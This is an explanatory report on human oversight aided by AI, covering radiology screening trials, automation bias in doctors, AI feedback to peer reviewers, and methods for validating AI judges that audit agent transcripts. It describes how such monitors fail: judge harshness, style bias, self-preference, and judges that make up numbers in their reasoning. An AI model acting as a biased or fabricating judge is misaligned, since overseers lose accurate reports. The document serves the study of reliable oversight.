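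The AI gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. According to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model*, one radiologist read examinations scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The AI also marked suspicious areas on the images, according to Lund University. This was a kind of routing in which the AI determined only how much human attention each examination got, and a radiologist still looked at every one.

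When radiologists suspect cancer, further tests soon show whether they are right. A cancer that they miss leaves no sign of the mistake at the time. The researchers therefore waited for interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear result and before the next screening, or within two years of the last one. These later diagnoses supply the missing reference answers, because they do not depend on what the AI or the radiologists thought of the original images. The share of cancers that screening caught, called sensitivity, is then

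cancers found at screening / (cancers found at screening + interval cancers).

The detection rates in the table come from Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in diagnosis.

| | With AI support | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Women without cancer whom screening correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

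Screening with AI support therefore caught a larger share of cancers without increasing false alarms. It also cut the radiologists' reading work by 44 percent, which implies about 12 percent of examinations went to a second reader.

However, screening found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, while interval cancers fell by only 0.2 per 1,000, a drop that could be due to chance. Random assignment should have given the two groups about the same number of cancers, so most of the extra ones would probably have come to light after the follow-up ended or never have harmed the woman. Catching the first kind early may save lives, but finding the second kind leads to needless treatment. Sánchez notes that the trial measured neither deaths nor overdiagnosis, so its standard for checking the screening results is good but incomplete.

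The AI was useful partly because it could detect some cancers that radiologists missed. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* examined past screenings and found that the version used in the trial gave its top score to 87 percent of the cancers found at screening and 45 percent of the interval cancers, which screening had missed. The trial did not test the AI alone, so it cannot show complementarity. It also cannot separate the effect of the risk scores from that of the marks.

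### When the AI is wrong, silent or switched off

Smaller studies show how the same kind of help can fail. In an experiment that Sánchez describes, 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. Very experienced readers rated 82 percent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 46 percent when it was wrong. For inexperienced readers, the share fell from 80 to 20 percent. The researchers had first shown them ten correct suggestions to build trust, then made 12 of the next 40 wrong, a far higher error rate than a system in clinical use would have.

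An AI can also mislead people by leaving a problem unmarked. In an eye-tracking study of ten British screening readers, also in Sánchez's review, the readers caught 71 percent of a set of cancers without help and 39 percent with help from an AI that had missed them. This somewhat supports the worry that people checking a conversation with highlighted passages would pay less attention to the rest, although the study was small and deliberately included many AI errors.

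Regular help might also weaken the skills people need when they work without it. During a colonoscopy, AI can mark possible adenomas, growths that may turn into cancer. In a randomised trial of 685 patients, it raised the share of patients in whom doctors found an adenoma from 40 to 55 percent. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied how doctors used to such a system performed without it. They compared colonoscopies done without AI at four Polish centres in the three months before the centres introduced the system and the three months after. Across 1,443 procedures by 19 experienced doctors, the share of patients with a detected adenoma fell from 28.4 to 22.4 percent.

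As Sánchez points out, this was an observational comparison, so the patients or the season may have differed. Once the system was available, doctors may also have chosen to work without it on patients less likely to have adenomas. The researchers adjusted for some differences and still found a drop, but only a trial that randomly assigned doctors to use AI could establish the cause. If the effect is real, it is a problem for routing, which relies on people's unaided judgement.

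### Doctors and chatbots

A language model gives a doctor a conclusion in fluent prose instead of a mark on an image. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024), 50 American doctors worked through written cases, half of them with access to GPT-4. Graders scored the doctors' reasoning without knowing who had used GPT-4. According to Sánchez, the median score was 76 percent with GPT-4 and 74 percent without, a difference that could easily be chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92 percent, so the doctors would have scored much higher by copying its answers.

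A second trial had a better result. *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care* reports that GPT-4 raised the scores of 92 doctors by 6.5 points on written cases about how to manage a patient's care. They spent about two minutes longer on each case, so some of the gain may have come from the extra thought.

Researchers in Pakistan tested how wrong AI advice affects doctors' diagnoses. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, 44 doctors who had taken a 20-hour course on using AI diagnosed six written cases with optional advice from ChatGPT. Half the doctors were offered advice with serious errors planted in three of the cases. They scored 73.3 percent, compared with 84.9 percent for those offered the original advice, a gap of 14 points after statistical adjustment. If the errors didn't affect scores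 on the other three cases, the gap on the affected cases was about 28 points, even though only about 70 percent of participants consulted ChatGPT, as NEJM Clinician reports.

Some of the gap may be the benefit that good advice gave the other doctors, rather than harm. The trial cannot separate the two because it had no group without AI. All the doctors had taken the training course, so the trial also cannot show whether the course helped.

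In a follow-up study, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) again planted errors in three of six cases. Half of the 72 doctors also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a traffic light based on how three other language models rated the advice. These doctors scored 7.6 points higher than the others (95 percent confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The warnings may work less well on natural errors, which the other models are more likely to share.

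### Better notes, same patients

All those doctors worked on written cases. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial with 9,691 real patients at 16 Kenyan clinics. The clinicians were 103 clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma and often work without a doctor to consult. For about half of the officers, GPT-4o read the patient's record as they typed and showed a green, yellow or red signal with advice.

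Treatment failed within two weeks for 2.2 percent of patients in the AI group and 2.0 percent in the other group. Failure included returning with the same symptoms, needing emergency care, or having a missed diagnosis. After adjusting for differences between clinicians and clinics, the researchers estimated that the odds of failure were 23 percent lower with AI, with a plausible range from 45 percent lower to 8 percent higher. They had planned the trial to detect a halving of the failure rate. They would have needed more than 100,000 patients to detect a modest effect on deaths and hospital admissions.

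Expert reviewers were more likely to find the diagnosis and treatment plan in a clinician's notes appropriate when the clinician had AI help. But clinicians could copy the AI's suggestions into their notes, so the reviewers may partly have been grading GPT-4o's writing.

Ignored advice was a bigger problem here than over-reliance, because alerts that clinicians ignore cannot make them more accurate. A panel of family doctors reviewed 1,000 of the AI's red alerts and judged 92 percent of the advice to be safe and appropriate, or mostly so. Clinicians fully followed the advice in only 20 percent of cases, and the panel considered their response unjustified in 72 percent of cases.

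### Advice for peer reviewers

Peer review is closer to an overseer's work on open-ended tasks, because reviewers judge long, technical papers and often disagree. *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?* (Thakkar, Yuksekgonul et al., 2025) cites an experiment at another AI conference in which two independent committees reached different decisions on about a quarter of the papers.

At ICLR 2025, a large AI conference, researchers randomly selected half of 44,831 reviews for feedback from a system of five language models. About an hour after a reviewer submitted a review, the system privately pointed out any vague criticisms, questions that the paper already answered, and rude remarks. It did not judge the paper or suggest new criticisms. Reviewers could ignore the feedback.

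Of the reviewers who received feedback, 27 percent revised their reviews, compared with 9 percent of the control group. Reviews in the half selected for feedback grew by 21 words on average, compared with 7 in the other half. Two researchers compared 100 revised reviews with the originals, without knowing which was which, and preferred the revised version 89 percent of the time. But all 100 came from reviewers who had adopted more than 60 percent of the suggestions, so the figure does not apply to the typical review.

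None of this measures accuracy. For example, one reviewer had complained that a paper tested its method only on image classification. The system suggested asking how the method might extend to object detection, and the reviewer pasted its questions into the review word for word. This made the review more specific and gave the paper's authors something to answer, but the reviewer's opinion of the paper may have been no more accurate than before. The two groups did not differ significantly in average score changes or in the share of papers accepted. The system also seldom pointed out misunderstandings, the category most closely related to accuracy, because the researchers let it do so only when it was certain and could quote the paper.

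The researchers could test accuracy by planting errors in papers, as McAleese and colleagues did with code, and checking whether reviewers who get the feedback find more of them.

### What an overseer of a general assistant lacks

AI help worked best when people had a narrow question to answer. Sánchez suggests that radiologists benefit because they can easily check a marked area by looking at it, while checking a diagnosis takes much the same reasoning as making one. Similarly, the fact-checkers who did better with quotations and no verdict had only the quotations to check. This explanation is still a hypothesis, since no trial has compared marked areas with suggested diagnoses on the same medical task.

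The Swedish radiologists also worked with a system whose error rate researchers could measure on past mammograms, because the task was the same in every examination. Someone overseeing a general assistant may have to judge both a program and a eulogy, and the error rate of the AI helping them on one is little guide to its error rate on the other. An organisation could get closer to the radiologists' situation by separating out a common type of request and measuring the helper's error rate on that type alone.

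Eventual outcomes are harder to obtain. Some of an assistant's work has them, such as code that later crashes or a forecast that turns out wrong, but a eulogy has no later outcome comparable to a diagnosis. Even where outcomes exist, they may be too rare to use, as in the Kenyan clinics, or arrive after the model has been replaced. The Swedish trial enrolled its last women in December 2022 and reported their interval cancers in January 2026. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 and had replaced it with GPT-6.2 Astra by November.

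## Validation studies: AI systems as judges of other AI systems

Developers rely heavily on AI judges because people can read only a small part of what an assistant writes, and outcomes often come too late to guide a release. To treat a judge's verdicts as measurements rather than opinions, a developer needs to know how often the judge is wrong and in which direction.

### How a judge works

Most AI judges are ordinary language models with special instructions. Google's Chrome for Developers guide *Set up a basic judge model (part 1)* lists four parts of a judge: the model, its settings, a system prompt with standing instructions, and a grading prompt for the item being judged. The judge may return a score, a pass or fail, or a preference between two answers.

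*PRL-Bench* (2026), a set of physics research problems, uses GPT-5 as its judge. The benchmark sets in advance how many points each final answer and intermediate result is worth, and GPT-5 scores each model's solution against this guide. The benchmark averages each model's scores over five attempts at every problem, which reduces the effect of a lucky attempt.

### Reading transcripts in bulk

In an automated audit, a judge reads transcripts, which record what an AI agent wrote and did, and flags the ones that people should examine. The AI safety organisation Apollo Research (2026) compared several models as judges on 2,904 transcripts of coding sessions. The researchers had inserted particular failures into the sessions, so they knew what the judges should find. At 20 minutes per transcript, one person would need about 24 working weeks to read them all.

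The judges scored the transcripts using a written severity guide, but some were consistently harsher than others. Gemini 2.5 Flash tended to give more severe scores, while Anthropic's Sonnet and Opus models gave milder ones. When a score triggers an alert, this difference can change how many alerts are raised. Suppose alerts go off at 7 out of 10, and a judge scores 20 of 1,000 transcripts at 7 or higher and 60 at 6. A second judge that ranked the transcripts in the same order but scored each one a point higher would raise 80 alerts instead of 20.

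Apollo Research also found that combining different models worked better than asking one model repeatedly, probably because a model that grades harshly does so on every run.

These planted failures, like the bugs inserted to test CriticGPT, may differ from natural ones. A session without a planted failure may still contain a natural one, so a flag there is not always a false alarm.

### Order, length and style

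An evaluator can test whether something other than quality affects an AI judge's decisions by keeping the content fixed and changing one thing at a time. For example, they can show the judge the same two answers in both orders, or the same answer with and without bullet points.

In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik tested five AI judges from four model families for bias. On a scale where 0 means no bias, the effect of the order of the answers was at most 0.04. The effect of style ranged from 0.10 to 0.76, and the judges mostly preferred text with headings, bullet points and similar formatting to plain prose.

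Among the five judges, Llama and two Gemini models preferred longer answers (0.24 to 0.44), Claude Sonnet 4 slightly preferred shorter ones (−0.12), and GPT-4o showed almost no preference (−0.04). When one answer was incomplete, all five chose the complete one 88 to 100 percent of the time, so they did not choose the shorter answer just because it was short.

An evaluator can control for the order of the answers by asking the judge twice, with the answers swapped the second time, and discarding verdicts that change. Style is harder to control for because assistants format their answers differently. A judge that strongly favors formatting might prefer a eulogy in bullet points, which would be no use to a son who has to read it aloud.

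### Judges that favour their own answers

If a model picks its own answer over another model's, it may be biased or its answer may be better. In *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) tried to separate these explanations by comparing answers of about equal quality.

Twenty models each answered the same 100 requests. Two other models, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored every answer from 0 to 10, and the researchers treated two answers as equal if their average scores differed by at most 0.25. Each of the twenty then compared its own answers with other models' answers that counted as equal. It saw every pair in both orders, and the researchers counted a choice only if the model picked its own answer both times.

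For a baseline, they had the same judge compare equally good answers from two other models. They designated one of the two as the target and counted how often the judge picked it in both orders. Then

self-preference = share of own answers chosen − share of targets chosen.

Here are four of the twenty judges:

| Judge | Own answer chosen in both orders | Target chosen in both orders | Self-preference, in points |
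|---|---|---|---|
| LongCat-Flash-Chat | 74.1% | 43.4% | +30.7 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 56.8% | 41.6% | +15.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3-0324 | 39.5% | 37.1% | +2.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 19.3% | 42.2% | −22.9 |

Eight judges significantly favoured their own answers, nine favoured other models' answers, and three showed no significant preference, so the common claim that AI judges prefer their own work is true of only some of them.

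The baseline does not seem to remove the effects of length and style, although Yang and colleagues believe it does. Either answer in a baseline pair can be the target, so a judge with completely consistent tastes would choose the target about half the time. A judge that always picks the longer answer, and also writes the longest answers, would then choose its own answer every time and score +50 points, even if it could not recognise its own writing. The measure shows that a judge favours its own answers but not why. The reason matters to a developer looking for a replacement judge, because a judge from another company with the same taste would favour the same model.

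The results also depend on which answers GPT-5 and Gemini rate as equal. Claude's negative score could mean that Claude underrates its own answers or that the other two models overrate them. Three human experts sorted 1,000 of the answers into groups of equal quality, and their groupings matched the automatic ones for 79.8 percent of pairs. The researchers had chosen close cases for this check.

A judge can also have no self-preference and still judge poorly. Llama-3.2-3B had a self-preference of almost zero, but it rarely chose the same answer when the order of the two answers was swapped, so it was apparently choosing by position. When one answer was clearly better, it picked that answer 51 percent of the time. Only three of the twenty judges picked the clearly better answer at least 80 percent of the time and had a self-preference within eight points of zero.

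Yang and colleagues had four judges choose the better answer separately on relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity, then took the majority of those choices. This reduced the judges' bias by an average of 31.5 percent. The method makes it harder for one attractive feature to determine the overall choice.

### Three checks from Google

*Google warns LLM judges are biased & unreliable* (Lagonsin, 2026) summarises guidance on auditing AI judges that Google published in October 2026. The guidance recommends testing whether a judge gives the same score twice, comparing its verdicts with those of human experts, and using several judges, some of which may each assess a single criterion.

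The first check catches vague instructions, but a judge can pass it and still be unreliable. *The Stability Trap* (2026) tested judges on whether AI systems in human resources had followed instructions. The judges' verdicts agreed more than 99 percent of the time across runs, but their reasoning was much less stable. For instructions that involved counting, the stability of the reasoning fell as low as 19 percent because the judges made up numbers.

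For the second check, Google advises against relying on simple agreement. Suppose 950 of 1,000 answers are acceptable and a judge approves all of them. The judge would agree with the experts 95 percent of the time but catch none of the 50 bad answers. Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, would be 0.

The third check can reveal when one judge has changed, but it is weaker evidence that the judges are right, because models make many of the same errors.

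### Could the judge replace one of the people?

People disagree with one another, so it is hard to say how much an AI judge must agree with them to be good enough. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) proposes testing whether the AI matches a group of people at least about as well as one of the group's own members does.

The test needs at least three people who have labelled the same 50 to 100 items. The evaluator leaves out one person, say Ana, and checks for each item whether her label or the AI's is closer to the other people's labels. Suppose the AI is closer on 17 of 100 items, Ana is closer on 23, and they tie on 60. Ties count for both, so the AI does at least as well as Ana on 77 percent of items, and she does at least as well as the AI on 83 percent.

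Ana is slightly ahead, but her labels cost much more. The test therefore subtracts a margin from her figure: 10 points for crowd workers, 15 for trained annotators and 20 for experts. If Ana is an expert, the AI's 77 percent only has to be significantly above 63 percent, which it is. If she is a crowd worker, it has to be significantly above 73 percent, and 100 items are too few to show that. The evaluator repeats this for every person, correcting for the number of tests, and the AI passes if it beats at least half of the people.

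Calderon and colleagues tested six models on ten sets of human labels. On eight of the ten, at least one model passed with plain instructions. On a ninth, which contains ratings of summaries, two models passed after seeing four worked examples. No model passed on the tenth, MT-Bench, in which experts compare two conversations with AI assistants. This is the task most like an overseer's, but the evidence against the models is weak because MT-Bench had only three experts and about two labels per item, so each expert's labels would usually have been compared with just one other person's. GPT-4o agreed with the majority 68 percent of the time, about as often as the experts agreed with one another (66 percent).

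In many large projects, different people label different items, which rules this test out. Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026), in *AltRA-Test*, replace one randomly chosen human label on each item with the AI's and measure whether agreement within the panel falls. They use a scale on which 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. If people's agreement is R, the AI passes when the fall is significantly smaller than

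0.1 × (1 − R).

The study tested 18 models on 20 datasets. The models passed in 71 of 201 combinations, or in 95 if each used the style of instructions that suited it best. All the models passed at rating sentiment in restaurant reviews, but none passed at judging persuasiveness.

One dataset, which consists of small photographs, has independently established labels, so it can be used to check the test itself. Eight of the nine combinations of model and instructions that were at least as accurate as the people passed the test. None of the 36 less accurate combinations passed.

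A pass shows that the AI is about as good as another person from the same group, but not how often it is wrong. A developer needs that number to report a failure rate.

### Correcting the judge's count

Suppose the harsher judge in the automated audit flags 80 of 1,000 transcripts, or 8 percent. Two numbers describe its mistakes. Sensitivity is the share of bad transcripts that it flags, and specificity is the share of harmless ones that it leaves alone. The flags are a mixture of real problems and false alarms:

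flagged rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate).

Solving for the true rate gives

true rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, take this correction from a 1978 method for estimating how common something is from an imperfect test. With a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.95, the true rate is

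(0.08 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.03 / 0.85 ≈ 3.5%.

The judge has caught about 32 of some 35 bad transcripts and raised 48 false alarms. If its specificity is 0.93 rather than 0.95, the estimated true rate falls from 3.5 percent to 0.01/0.83, or about 1.2 percent. Sensitivity matters much less here, since lowering it from 0.90 to 0.80 would only raise the estimate from 3.5 to 4.0 percent. When nearly all transcripts are harmless, even a low false-alarm rate can produce more false alarms than there are real problems.

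People have to measure both numbers by checking a sample themselves. Chrome for Developers' *Set up a basic judge model (part 2)* recommends 30 to 50 human-rated examples for adjusting a judge's instructions, but that is far too few to measure these numbers precisely. If people check 40 harmless transcripts and find that the judge wrongly flagged two, its measured specificity is 95 percent, but its true specificity could plausibly be anywhere from 83 to 99 percent. The true rate of bad transcripts could then be anywhere from zero to about 8 percent.

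Lee and colleagues also give a confidence interval. When problems are rare and the judge has read a very large number of transcripts, its margin of error is roughly

1.96 × (1 − true rate) × √(specificity × (1 − specificity) / m) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1),

where m is the number of harmless transcripts that people have checked. For a margin of one percentage point in the example, m has to be about 2,350. Having the judge read more transcripts would not reduce this number.

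The correction can still be worth the work. AICET's *LLM-As-a-Judge Evaluations*, from the National University of Singapore, reports that a related method, based on five human-labelled datasets, cut the largest error in its estimates to 1.2 percent, half the error of the best panel of 14 models without such a correction.

Evaluators can deliberately include a higher share of bad transcripts in the human-checked sample than in the remaining transcripts. But the judge's sensitivity and specificity must be the same in both groups, and they may differ between the assistants it judges. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) therefore warns against using one correction for several models without justification. Suppose the judge flags 8 percent of assistant A's transcripts and 9 percent of assistant B's. Using the sensitivity and specificity measured on A, the corrected rates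 are 3.5 and 4.7 percent, so B looks worse. But if the judge's specificity on B's transcripts is 0.93, perhaps because it wrongly flags more of them for their plain style, B's true rate is 2.4 percent and B is better.

### When the answer key is wrong

All these methods treat the human labels as correct. This becomes a serious problem when the system has knowledge that the people checking it lack.

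Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *TheoPhysEval*, gave AI agents 50 unpublished physics problems, each of which a world expert could typically solve in about a day or less. They asked for numerical answers that would be hard to guess and compared the agents' answers with the experts'. They decided against an AI judge because it would add another source of error.

GPT-6 Astra got 49 of the 50 problems right when it could search the web. Its score was lower at first because several more of its answers did not match the key. The researchers went back to the experts, who found and corrected subtle errors in their own solutions to those problems. Astra's answers to them all turned out to be right.

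An invented example shows what such errors do to the validation of a judge. Suppose that an assistant gets 49 of 50 problems right, the key is wrong on three of those 49, and a perfect judge flags only the one real mistake. According to the key, the assistant made four mistakes and the judge caught one of them, so its sensitivity appears to be 25 percent and its specificity 100 percent. The correction formula then turns the judge's accurate 2 percent into

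(0.02 + 1 − 1) / (0.25 + 1 − 1) = 8%,

which is exactly the key's own wrong count. The better the assistant is, the larger the share of its apparent mistakes that are really mistakes in the key.

The Alternative Annotator Test has the same weakness. Calderon and colleagues prove that when people choose between fixed labels, a judge that always predicts the majority's choice gets the best possible score. A judge that is right where most people are wrong loses points. If people tend to approve of persuasive wrong answers, as in the experiments on training for human approval, a judge can pass the test by approving of them too.

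Disagreement with the answer key is a reason to look again, but a score alone gives the expert nothing to examine. If a judge gives a solution 3 out of 10 and the expert would have given it 9, either could be wrong. With a derivation, the expert can find the first step that differs from their own and check it. In one of the physics problems, two weaker models applied five-dimensional formulas from a published paper to a four-dimensional problem. An expert who saw those formulas in the derivation would know what had gone wrong without trusting any model's overall verdict.

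A derivation also protects against the opposite error, a right number from a bad argument. *PHYRD* (2026), another physics benchmark, notes that a matching number alone does not show that an argument is valid. Few physics derivations are in a form that a proof checker could verify, so a person usually still has to read them. The judge's explanation is a poor substitute, because its reasons may change from run to run while its verdict stays the same.

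Rechecking only the answers that differ can miss shared mistakes. Chandra and colleagues describe rechecking answers that they had marked wrong. If an expert and an agent had made the same mistake, their numbers would have matched and nobody would have had a reason to recheck them. To estimate how often this happens, researchers would also have to recheck a random sample of the answers that they had marked right.

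### Judging a eulogy by agreement

Creative work may have no derivation to check and no correct verdict. When people disagree about a eulogy because their tastes differ, there is no true rate for the formula to estimate, and a judge that agrees with the majority only matches the majority's taste.

Low human agreement also makes the test easier to pass. In the datasets that Omar and colleagues used, human agreement was 0.04 for preferences between AI-generated videos and 0.01 for synthetic speech. At 0.01, the allowed fall in agreement is about 0.1, which is larger than the agreement itself. In simulations, judges that answered at random began to pass when human agreement dropped below 0.1, so the researchers recommend using the test only when human agreement is at least 0.2.

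Even above that level, a judge can pass while ignoring a minority. When Omar and colleagues simulated two groups of people with different views, a judge that followed the larger group usually passed. They suggest testing the judge separately against each group. Trained writers and general readers disagreed about human and AI prose, so a judge that matched one group well would probably fail against the other. The developer would have to decide whose taste the judge should represent before collecting labels.
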